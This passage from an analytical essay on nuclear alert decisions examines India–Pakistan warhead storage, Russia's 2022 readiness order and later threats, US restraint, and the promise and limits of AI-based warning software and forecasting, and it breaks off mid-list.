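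The arrangement also requires both sides to trust the intermediary. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) emphasizes the two countries' confidence that neither will force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Outside reassurance can support that confidence but cannot easily replace it. Yusuf and Zeb think American sympathy for India in 2019 left Pakistani leaders unsure whether Washington was still an honest broker. If Pakistani leaders stop believing American reassurances, they will have to judge Indian readiness from their own much poorer evidence.

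### Time to think, or weapons on the road

Supporters of separate storage can point to several dangerous incidents that passed without a nuclear launch. When warheads are kept in depots, leaders cannot respond to a hoax call or an unidentified missile with a nuclear strike within the hour. Pakistani leaders could wait for daylight in 2019, and American officials have had time to make calls. Yusuf and Zeb also find no public evidence that Pakistan even began the preparatory steps in any of the crises they studied. However, their cases begin in 2001 and so exclude Kargil, where the evidence of such steps is strongest.

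The argument against keeping nuclear weapons in storage is that the weapons must eventually move, possibly under fire. Convoys can crash or be attacked, and they look like preparation for a strike. A commander who fears losing the storage site also has a reason to hand out weapons, and perhaps authority over them, sooner than he would like. Short-range weapons increase these risks. The Tribune's *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric* dates the arrival of Pakistan's Nasr missile, which has a range of 60 kilometers, to 2011. The missile is of little use unless its crews take it close to the front, where it would be exposed to Indian aircraft and artillery.

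The two arguments are about different moments, and in the 2025 crisis much would have depended on when the order came. If assembly and dispersal took two days and Pakistan had started after the Pahalgam attack, its crews would have finished well before the first Indian strike, but the order would have rested on the weakest evidence. If Pakistan had started on the night of 7 May, they would have finished on the 9th, just before the attacks on the air bases. An order given after the strike on Nur Khan would have had the strongest evidence behind it but been the most dangerous to carry out, because the convoys would have left while India was showing that it could hit bases across the country.

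The record so far supports slow assembly, but neither side seems to have tried to destroy the other's nuclear weapons in those crises. That record is a weaker guide now that conventional missiles can reliably hit airfields. India's answer is to put some weapons on submarines, so that they never have to be moved in a crisis. Pakistani officials treat this as a threat. Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the NCA, argued in London that armed submarine patrols point toward a first-strike posture, and complained that India gives no advance notice of its submarine missile tests, according to Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026). The complaint about tests is reasonable, but the larger claim is weak because governments usually send missiles to sea so that the missiles can survive a first strike.

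Pakistan may still respond in kind. In October 2026 Kidwai, now also an NCA adviser, said Pakistan could review its deployment options, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026). He did not announce a change. Pakistan has no nuclear-armed submarines, so its quickest option would be to keep some warheads on mobile missiles. That would reduce the need to move convoys during an attack, but it would also remove much of the delay that has protected Pakistan's leaders from acting on a false alarm.

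## Nuclear readiness announced in public since 2022

Pakistan's government announced a meeting of its nuclear command in May 2025 but apparently never held it. Russia had made a more formal announcement three years earlier. At a televised Kremlin meeting on 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin ordered his defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, to put Russia's deterrence forces into a "special mode of combat duty". According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he cited aggressive statements by NATO officials and complained of hostile economic measures. He did not claim that anyone was preparing to attack Russia.

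### What the "special mode" changed

The phrase in Putin's order matched none of Russia's known alert levels, according to Good Authority's *Here's what high combat alert for Russia's nuclear forces means*. Many news organizations reported a "high alert" anyway. According to Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces* (2022), American officials avoided that term, and one called the order "escalatory" without giving details.

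Russia already had most of its long-range missiles on alert, but it could still have armed its bombers or taken shorter-range warheads out of storage. A month after the order, Podvig (2022), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, saw no sign that any of those warheads had moved. He thought the order had mostly meant putting more people on duty and telling them to be vigilant.

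Podvig also suggested that the military may have switched on communication lines that can carry a launch order, or issued preliminary authorizations that would take effect only if an attack actually happened. Outsiders could not have seen either step. Either would strengthen positive control by making an order to retaliate more likely to get through after a strike on Moscow, but it would also remove one of the barriers to a mistaken or unauthorized order.

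Moscow described only a change in staffing. On 28 February Shoigu reported that the command posts of the missile forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and the long-range bombers were working with extra personnel (Mazurenko, *Nuclear weapons*, 2022). The next day submarines began an exercise in the Barents Sea, and missile units in Siberia dispersed Yars mobile launchers into the forest (PIR Center, *Special Mode Of Combat Duty*, 2022). Both moves count as warning indicators, though they are also ordinary training.

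The British defense secretary, Ben Wallace, said Britain had detected no "significant change" in Russia's nuclear posture. Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress on 8 March that Moscow had not publicly announced a heightened nuclear alert since the 1960s. She added that the United States had seen no force-wide changes beyond those seen in earlier periods of tension.

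### Washington's reply

President Biden did not change the American alert level. His press secretary, Jen Psaki, said that the administration saw no reason to change it and that provocative talk about nuclear weapons increased the risk of miscalculation. On 2 March Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin postponed a test flight of a Minuteman III missile planned for that week. His spokesman said the United States did not want to do anything that others could misunderstand. The Air Force canceled the test a month later.

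These test missiles fly from Vandenberg, as the Atlas did in October 1962, but this time civilian leaders noticed the scheduled test and considered how it might look. The danger was already smaller than in 1962 because, under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other before such launches.

Biden could also wait without much risk because American missiles were already on alert. Raising the level would mainly have meant arming bombers, the step most likely to alarm Moscow.

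### The warning of autumn 2022

American officials became much more worried seven months later, although Russia had announced no new change in readiness. In September the Ukrainian army broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv. Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said he would defend Russian territory by all available means, and that this was not a bluff. In the south, Ukraine was threatening to trap Russian troops at Kherson against the Dnipro river. Officials in Washington thought Putin might use a small nuclear weapon to prevent a collapse.

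Most published accounts of the intelligence come from journalists who spoke to unnamed officials. The New York Times reported in November 2022 that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and that Putin had not taken part. Jim Sciutto of CNN, in *The Return of Great Powers* (2024), also describes intercepted discussions of a nuclear strike. According to his sources, American intelligence never saw Russia preparing weapons for one.

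In *New Cold Wars* (2024), David Sanger writes that the CIA put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent or higher if Russian lines collapsed and Ukraine looked able to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that the estimate rose from 5 percent to 10 and then to 50, and connects the increase with the danger to Russian troops at Kherson.

Sanger's figure is conditional on a Russian collapse, and retellings often drop that condition. If analysts had given such a collapse a one in five chance, for example, the overall danger from it would have been one in ten, still an extraordinary risk. Nobody can check the estimate, because Russia withdrew from Kherson in November with its army largely intact. William Burns, who headed the CIA at the time, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk. His remark is good evidence that the agency believed its warning, but not that the estimate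 was right.

The intelligence was also ambiguous. Officers in a nuclear-armed army are supposed to discuss when they might use their weapons, and those who suspect that someone is listening may say things to influence the listener. The lack of visible preparations, however, was only partly reassuring. Podvig had written in March that the United States would almost certainly notice if Russia moved warheads out to its units, but officials told Sciutto they were not sure they would detect preparations to use a single small weapon.

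Washington again left its nuclear forces as they were. The White House said in early October that it saw no reason to adjust its posture and no indication that Russia was about to use nuclear weapons. It warned Russia directly instead. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and said that officials had spelled them out to Moscow in private. Austin telephoned Shoigu on 21 October and, according to Woodward, told him that if Russia used any nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider the limits it had observed in Ukraine.

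Two days later Shoigu called several Western ministers and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments feared the claim was a pretext, and international inspectors found nothing to support it. Burns met his Russian counterpart in Ankara in November. American officials also encouraged China and India to speak out, and President Xi publicly opposed nuclear threats early that month.

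Russia and NATO both held their annual nuclear exercises in the second half of October. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that canceling a long-planned exercise because of the war would send the wrong signal.

### Two submarines that nobody could find

On 1 August 2025 President Trump wrote on his social media site that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate" areas. He was answering Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, who had alluded to a Soviet system designed to retaliate even if the leadership was dead. In late September Trump spoke of one or two submarines, said they were hidden and said he hoped he would not need them, according to Lenta.ru's *Медведев вспомнил про якобы отправленные Трампом к побережью России подлодки* (2026).

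Outsiders could not check this. All American submarines have nuclear reactors, but most carry only conventional weapons, and Trump did not specify which type he meant. If he meant missile submarines, they may already have been where the Navy wanted them, since several are at sea on any given day and their missiles can reach Russia from far out in the ocean. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, made a similar point, saying that American submarines were always on combat duty.

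Any move toward the Russian coast by the submarines Trump said he would deploy would have shortened their missiles' flight time and Moscow's warning. Medvedev joked in February 2026 that "we still haven't found them", as quoted in TASS's *Russia 'has not found' any submarines Trump said he would deploy*. His joke doesn't establish whether the submarines moved, since a navy that had located an American missile submarine would want to keep that secret.

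Trump explained his order publicly, but no visible activity accompanied it, whereas Nixon in 1969 ordered bombers armed and flown without saying why.

### Threats and exercises in 2026

No government outside South Asia appears to have announced a higher nuclear alert level between January and late November 2026, but several statements came close enough to confuse people. On 15 July Nikolai Patrushev, an aide to Putin, said that Russia's naval nuclear forces were in "full combat readiness", according to Vesti.bg's *Москва* (2026). The highest of the four Soviet alert levels has the same name, but Patrushev was talking about plans for the navy up to 2050 and almost certainly meant that the submarines were in good order. Satellite images from May had shown drone netting over at least two of these submarines at their base in Kamchatka, to protect them against conventional attack.

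In May the Russian Defense Ministry announced an exercise in raising nuclear-capable units to their highest readiness. *Russian military practices raising nuclear-capable units to highest combat readiness* (Teslova, 2026) reports that the forces included more than 64,000 people, 200 missile launchers and eight strategic missile submarines. The ministry said it had delivered nuclear munitions to field storage points, where crews practiced fitting them to Iskander short-range missiles and moving secretly to launch positions. The ministry did not prove that the munitions were live. Still, the exercise involved far more visible activity than followed the 2022 order.

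Russia made the sharpest threat in a diplomatic note to NATO in late September about Kaliningrad, its region between Poland and Lithuania. The note said Russia would be ready to use all its forces, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO tried to isolate the region, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sends Nuclear Warning to NATO as Tensions Rise in the Baltic* (2026). ProTV.md's *Rusia avertizează NATO* reports that the Russian embassy in Brussels then published a version that mentioned only the "entire arsenal". NATO thought the note was mainly a reply to one of its air exercises in August.

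Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor, said there was no imminent threat and that the alliance would detect any Russian buildup, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO tells Russia to stop nuclear threats, Rutte says*. He told reporters that he did not take the threat "too seriously, but, of course, we had to respond", as quoted in *Rutte on Russia's nuclear threats* (2026). NATO went ahead with plans for its October nuclear exercise, according to National Security News' *NATO presses ahead with nuclear exercise despite Russia's warning* (2026).

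The United States also made an announcement that autumn, but it was meant to calm people. When its annual nuclear exercise, Global Thunder, began on 22 October, U.S. Strategic Command warned that bomber flights might increase and said the exercise was not a response to any country or current event, according to UA.News' *The U.S. has begun its annual strategic nuclear forces exercises*. Such notices help, but a cautious Russian analyst would remember that Moscow used sham exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia.

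### What an announcement is worth as an indicator

American officials tried to keep the alerts of 1960, 1969 and 1973 out of the news, while taking steps that Soviet intelligence could observe. Since 2022 governments have mostly announced their nuclear readiness in public while taking few steps that foreign intelligence could observe. These announcements also reach voters, allies and the other side's public, who cannot observe bomber movements themselves.

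Announcements take little money or effort, so they would count for little under Grabo's rule about expensive and disruptive steps. They also become weaker evidence of real preparation as bluffing governments make them more often. Suppose a government preparing to use nuclear weapons would announce higher readiness in half of tense months, and a government that only wanted to frighten people would do so in one out of twenty. An announcement should then multiply the odds of real preparation by ten. If bluffing governments also start making announcements in half of tense months, a new one should not change the odds at all.

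Reassuring statements have the same weakness. In June 2021 Biden and Putin jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and Putin gave his order eight months later. Putin, Trump and Xi repeated the statement at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026). Within days, Medvedev published an article arguing that Russian doctrine in effect permits a preventive nuclear strike, according to Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026).

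Analysts can still learn from an announcement what a government wants. Putin's order came as Western countries were deciding how far to help Ukraine, and Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) interprets his later threats as attempts to bully and coerce, not as signs that he wants a nuclear war. An announcement also gives analysts a reason to check storage sites and bomber bases that day, and if nothing has moved, the threat is probably political.

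That check may be getting harder. In March 2022, the best reason for calm was that warheads had stayed in storage. Four years later, Russia announced the delivery of nuclear munitions to the field as training. If it does this every year, analysts will have to judge whether a convoy is part of an exercise without trusting Russia's announcement.

### Answering with restraint

Senator James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, criticized the test's postponement in 2022 because he thought such tests kept the American deterrent credible. A broader version of his objection is that restraint rewards the threat, because other leaders may try the same thing if one televised sentence can stop an American missile test. Waiting also loses time if the announcement turns out to be the first step in a real preparation, since American bombers would need a day or more to arm.

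One argument for American restraint is that Russia had done little more than add staff to its command posts. Arming American bombers would have been a much bigger step, and Moscow might have responded by arming its own. Burr and Kimball worried in April 2022 that if Putin raised alert levels further, accidents or miscalculations could cause an escalation that nobody wanted. An American alert would have added to that danger. It would also have turned a war between Russia and Ukraine into a nuclear confrontation with Washington, which may have been how Putin wanted the war to appear.

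It is hard to tell whether restraint encouraged later threats. Russia kept making them, but it might have done so whatever Washington did, because they had almost no downside for it. Western caution in Ukraine also does not prove that the February 2022 order worked, because Biden had already ruled out sending American troops in December 2021.

Restraint was the better choice in both episodes of 2022. An alert would have added little protection because American submarines were already at sea. Washington could also threaten serious consequences without changing the status of its nuclear forces, as Austin did in October. Postponing the test is harder to defend as a precedent, since Russia would have received notice of the test anyway. Stoltenberg's approach of holding scheduled exercises without adding to them gives an adversary less to fear or gain. That approach would no longer be enough if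 warheads left storage outside an announced exercise or crews began arming bombers.

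## How automated analysis turns indicators into a warning estimate

Software now does a growing share of the work of spotting military activity, such as a convoy, before an analyst judges whether it belongs to an exercise. In the 1980s, KGB officers in London sent Moscow a RYAN report every two weeks. Companies now sell American intelligence agencies automatic detections of aircraft and vehicles within hours of a satellite's pass. An automated warning system combines such detections with other data and gives an analyst a probability or a ranked list of alerts.

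### From a satellite image to an alert

An intelligence agency that wants to know whether a country is arming its bombers starts by collecting data. Optical satellites photograph the bases on clear days, and radar satellites can image them at night and through cloud. Receivers pick up radio signals, and even when the messages are encrypted, the volume of traffic shows when a headquarters becomes busier. Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, so a tanker aircraft that stops broadcasting leaves a gap in its track. The agency also gathers public text, such as local news, airspace closure notices, and posts by the families of recalled crews.

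Software then searches this material for objects and changes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the American government, buys some of this work from companies. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, describes a contract to identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. Maxar, now called Vantor, also combines optical and radar images to detect changes on the ground, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. A third contract covers "dark" fleets, ships that hide their movements, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness* (2026). Contract announcements show what the agency is buying but not how often the software is right.

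The next step, called fusion, matches records from different sources to the same place and time. Six trucks at a weapons store, a burst of radio traffic and a halt in training flights then appear as one event. The system compares that event with the base's normal pattern. If the store averages two truck visits a day, with a standard deviation of one, a count of six is four standard deviations above the average.

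To turn an unusual event into a probability, the system also needs an estimate of how much more likely each sign is when a country is preparing an attack than when it isn't. If the trucks are five times as likely and the radio traffic three times as likely, the two signs together multiply the odds of an attack by 15, provided they are independent. A record of normal activity can't supply these ratios, because six trucks may be very rare at that base and still be as likely before an inspection as before an attack.

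### Finding missile launchers

Most published tests cover only one of these steps. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained software on 101 Chinese air-defense sites, then had it search about 90,000 square kilometers of China's southeast coast, where they knew of 16 others. The software was more than 99 percent accurate in tests on labeled images. In the search, it found all 16 sites but also flagged 338 places that had none, so fewer than one in twenty flags was correct.

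The detector did so much worse in the search because the sites were rare. The software examined nearly 20 million small pieces of the images, and even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes across that many pieces. Cannaday and colleagues then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and checked each flagged place for them. One combination cut the false flags to 39 without losing a real site, and another cut them to 11 but missed one.

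Even a detector that is usually wrong can save people a lot of time. In an earlier study by the same group, analysts checked some 2,100 places that software had flagged in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. Each false detection took them only a second or so, so they could tolerate many.

Mobile nuclear launchers are harder to find than air-defense sites, which are fixed and have a distinctive layout. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) claimed more than 95 percent accuracy for its own method on airplanes, cars and ships. It also reported that earlier software had scored at most 30 percent on a common measure of detection. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and both are old for a fast-moving field.

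If software made false detections at the same rate as in the Chinese search, it would mark about 42 wrong places in the 11,300 square kilometers that a launcher could reach in two hours. Checking for parts such as launch pads would reduce that to about five. The real number would probably be higher, because a lone launcher under a camouflage net has no launch pads around it to confirm the detection. The launcher might also drive away before the next satellite passed.

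### Warning systems in use and in experiments

The American military built Raven Sentry in Afghanistan in 2019 to predict insurgent attacks on towns and government centers. The system used unclassified material, including news, weather, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, reported in the journal Parameters in 2024 that it had reached about 70 percent accuracy by October 2020, roughly as good as human analysts and much faster. It shut down when American forces left in August 2021. Raven Sentry is one of the few real trials of automated warning, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of its warnings were false, and its designers had years of frequent attacks to learn from.

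In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025), Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger looked for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in the orbits of 2,544 Russian space objects. They trained a separate model on each object's past orbits and counted later observations that did not fit. The share of these anomalies rose from 0.19 percent in a baseline period between February and August 2021 to 3.01 percent in the six months before the invasion and 27.83 percent in the two years after it.

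The study's choice of baseline weakens what looks like an impressive warning. The baseline months were in the models' training data, so the models would fit them well. Anomalies jumped sharply in September 2021, just after the training data ended, and kept growing for two years. That growth could reflect a war, but also models going out of date or rising solar activity disturbing low orbits. One of the most striking anomalies came from a small educational satellite built by a Russian university. Running the same method on a year without an invasion would be a better test.

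Public claims about nuclear-relevant warning come mostly from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which NORAD and U.S. Northern Command began in December 2020. According to Northern Command, the first was a digital tabletop exercise to develop AI alerts of "peer-level threat movements", and U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, took part. The third, in July 2021, involved all 11 American combatant commands. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported that in the scenario, a rival such as China or Russia threatened a supply route like the Panama Canal.

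General Glen VanHerck, who headed both commands, told reporters in a briefing covered by Defense Daily that the software could give warning days earlier, rather than minutes or hours. If data from one sensor crossed a threshold, the system could direct another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look. He explained in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* that the satellites and radars had already been collecting the data. Previously, analysts might never have looked at a given image, but the software could examine it within minutes.

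The added days therefore came from processing old kinds of data faster, which is plausible, but that does not mean the software could tell what an adversary intended. In the third experiment, real forces responded to simulated threats, according to The Watch (2021). A simulated enemy can test whether data reach the right people, but it is a poor test of how often the system would raise false alarms about a real enemy. The last stage also went beyond warning, with a tool called Matchmaker that offered options for deterrence and defense, according to Air University.

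The Pentagon's best-known system of this kind is Maven, which began in 2017 as software for spotting objects in drone video. A week into its first combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. It has since become a general platform for military data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Lawfare cites reports that American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran and in capturing Venezuela's president.

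GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models and 5,000 afterward. These rates measure speed in choosing targets during a war and are no evidence that Maven can recognize preparations for one. Its recent accuracy is not public, and the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast complained that the government would not disclose whether such systems work at all.

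### AI forecasts of world events

Forecasting tournaments provide better public evidence, because the questions concern real events and the organizers score every answer. AI systems improved quickly on them in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, still had people in the lead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A review of its analyses up to May, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), found the professionals ahead in all four quarterly comparisons with the best AI systems. (The last of these was in the spring of 2025, and one of the four leads was small enough to be chance.)

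By July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

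Several objections limit what these results prove. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do today. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment calls this a fatal weakness, though the company sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer. The Cup's human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company compares such wins to exhibition matches, but he too thinks AI systems are now close to human performance.

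On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, which already summarizes other people's judgment. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster had beaten that price, after correcting for the large number tested. A good score on these questions may therefore come largely from copying the market. Copying would not help a forecaster detect a secret order to load bombers, because no market would have useful information about it.

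These systems are probably good enough to help warning analysts with questions about elections, border clashes or the next round of sanctions. They have less of a record on the conditional questions a leader considering an alert would ask, such as what Moscow would do if American bombers went on alert. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

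A tournament also can't check forecasts of an event that almost never happens. Suppose one system puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 0.1 percent every month and another puts it at 1 percent. Scoring them for 25 years would barely separate the two estimates, because even if the second were right, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no attack in that time.

### What an alarm does to the probability

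An invented example shows what a warning system can contribute. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adversary is preparing to attack. This is the base rate, the probability before anyone considers whether the system has raised an alarm. Suppose also that the system detects 95 percent of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of the weeks when there are none.

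In 100,000 such weeks, an adversary would be preparing an attack in 100, and the system would catch 95 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 1,998 of the other 99,900 weeks. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability that an adversary is preparing an attack from 0.1 percent to about 4.5 percent.

A second alarm helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that whatever caused a false alarm in the first system would not also cause one in the second. With the same error rates, it raises the probability to about 69 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

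| Before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% |

If the second alarm only repeats the first system's reading of the same data, the probability stays at 4.5 percent. A closer look at the same place can add information, but only if it examines something new, as the search for launch pads in China did.

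False alarms from different sensors are not necessarily independent. A large exercise would put trucks on the road for a satellite to detect and, at the same time, fill the airwaves with signals for a radio receiver to pick up. Suppose that whenever the first system gives a false alarm, the second also gives one half the time. Two alarms then raise the probability to about 8 percent, instead of the 69 percent they would give if false alarms were independent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of monitoring systems, also notes that events affecting many people at once push the rate of false alerts above what independence would predict.

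Text data has the same weakness. If a program had counted news stories about Pakistan's nuclear command in May 2025, each repeat of the Reuters report would have looked like further confirmation of a meeting that apparently never took place.

### When the probability is high enough to alert

Whether a leader should raise the alert level depends on the consequences of a needless alert and of failing to alert before an attack, as well as on the 4.5 percent probability. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming. Let C be the loss an alert causes if no attack is coming, including accidents and the chance that it provokes the adversary. Let B be the loss an alert prevents if an attack is coming, minus the loss the alert itself causes.

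An alert then brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth ordering when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so a single alarm at 4.5 percent falls short. If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and the same alarm justifies an alert. Two leaders could accept all the system's estimates and still disagree about whether to raise the alert level, because they value the outcomes differently.

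They may also disagree about the risk that a needless alert starts a war, which nobody can measure. Suppose an alert would avert a tenth of the harm from an attack, and that the main cost of a needless alert is the risk of starting an equally destructive war. If that risk is 1 in 200, B is 20 times C. If it is 1 in 500, B is 50 times C. Nobody can tell from the handful of worldwide alerts since 1959 which figure is closer to the truth.

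More burdensome measures should have higher thresholds. Asking an analyst to look at a photograph takes almost no effort, so software should send one even when an attack is very unlikely. Recalling crews from leave is a greater burden, and loading bombs onto bombers is greater still. The formula also includes only two choices, going on alert or doing nothing, while leaders can often wait a day for better evidence.

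Whoever sets the system's own threshold faces a similar tradeoff, since fewer false alarms mean more missed events. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measured this tradeoff by testing a forecasting model on financial data. With a target of one false alert every two years for each security, the model caught 11.5 percent of the rare episodes it was meant to predict. At two false alerts a year, it caught 42.5 percent, typically about six trading days ahead. A government that wanted to detect nearly every preparation for war would probably have to accept many more false alarms.

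### Too few cases, and adversaries who adapt

The 95 percent detection rate in the example would be the hardest number to justify in a real system. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so designers have no successful warnings to learn from and no way to count misses. They can train a model on conventional invasions, as Kurtenbach and colleagues did, or on exercises, which that team suggests as a next step. A model trained on exercises might become very good at detecting readiness, but it would not learn how readiness before an attack differs from readiness for practice.

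Past crises are also a poor test for language models because the training data includes how they ended. A model that correctly predicts no war in October 1962 may be reproducing the known outcome instead of forecasting it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models instructed to act as if they had no information about an outcome still performed very differently from models that actually had none.

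Exercises also make it harder for designers to decide what counts as normal. If they leave Russia's May 2026 exercise out of the normal pattern, a repeat will set off an alarm. Including it will make the system less likely to raise an alarm the next time warheads move to field storage, even if the exercise is a cover for real preparations. The normal pattern can also change for other reasons. A model trained on data from before the 2025 drone attacks would flag the new routine of Russia's bombers as suspicious.

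An adversary who knows roughly what the software looks for can hide its preparations. A government could send trucks to its weapons stores every week until six of them no longer looked unusual, or move warheads when no satellite was overhead. Suppose such tricks cut the detection rate in the example from 95 percent to 40. The probability of an attack after an alarm would then be about 2 percent instead of 4.5. A week without an alarm would lower the probability from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,600, instead of about 1 in 20,000.

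Intent is the hardest thing to observe. Intercepted messages sometimes help, but the Russian discussions that American intelligence reportedly picked up in 2022 did not reveal what Putin would decide. A modern system monitoring American bases in October 1969 would probably have raised its estimate of the danger each time it detected new activity, although Nixon had no plan to attack.

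## How automated warning could change the decision to alert

Better warning software could lead to fewer nuclear alerts or to more. Much depends on whether leaders use an earlier warning to wait for better evidence or to start loading bombers sooner.

### The case for automated warning

American commanders mainly want speed from AI. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said AI should preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. An earlier commander, General Anthony Cotton, said advanced systems could inform commanders faster, "but we must always maintain a human decision in the loop", according to Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM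 commander says humans will control nuclear weapons*.

Both men were talking about AI in general, but its speed could also help with decisions to alert. In 1973 a bomber at Pease was ready seventeen hours after its pilot got the call. If an adversary starts preparing three days before it means to attack, and leaders find out with only one day left, they have to order the bombers loaded almost at once. If they find out on the first day, they can spend two days looking for better evidence and still have the bombers ready in time.

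Software could also show that an adversary is not mobilizing. With today's satellites and software, Kissinger's group might have learned within hours on the night of 24 October 1973 whether Soviet troops were boarding aircraft for Egypt. Daily automated checks of every known storage site could routinely give leaders the kind of reassurance they had in early 2022, when no Russian warheads seemed to have moved. These checks would only help with activity that satellites or receivers can detect, so detecting no activity would provide little information about submarines already at sea.

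Automated systems might also miss fewer signs. With a system that combined reports from different agencies, Leonard Perroots might have learned within a day about the Soviet nuclear preparations in Poland in 1983. But he was not sure he would still have advised waiting if he had known, so better information might have led to an American alert during Able Archer.

### The case against

In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that military AI may shorten decision times even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system. They add that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker toward acting. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI "enhances strategic warning" but argues that it also brings vulnerability and uncertainty that could lead to inadvertent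 nuclear escalation.

Earlier warning could leave leaders feeling that they have less time, because software can detect that preparations have begun without being able to predict when an attack will come. Leaders in the example above can wait two days only if they know that they have three. If they don't know this, each day of waiting looks like a gamble. The earliest signs are also usually the most ambiguous.

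More software also means more alarms. A system that gives a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet weeks will do so about once a year for each country it watches. If an agency ran ten such systems on different indicators, and their false alarms were independent, at least one would sound in about 18 percent of quiet weeks, which is nine or ten weeks a year. Officials would then either take many needless precautions or get used to ignoring alarms.

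The numbers can also look more exact than they are. The 4.5 percent chance of attack in the earlier example depended on a base rate that nobody knows. Base rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 would put the chance of attack after the same alarm anywhere from 0.5 to 32 percent.

Finally, a leader who wanted an alert for reasons other than warning, as Nixon did in 1969, could justify it by pointing to a high score. Officials who fear blame would also have a reason to act on a high score they did not believe, because waiting would leave a record that they had ignored it.

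The United States can usually wait, whatever the software reports, because it already has submarines at sea. Pakistan and China would gain more from early notice because they may have to move warheads out of storage. But a false alarm would also do them more harm, since acting on it would remove the delay that separate storage provides.

### How two warning systems could set each other off

Past alerts seldom provoked a larger alert on the other side. Faster and more sensitive software in both countries could make that more likely:

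1. Country A's system flags extra trucks at one of country B's weapons stores. They are there for an inspection, but A's analysts now put the chance of an attack at 4.5 percent.
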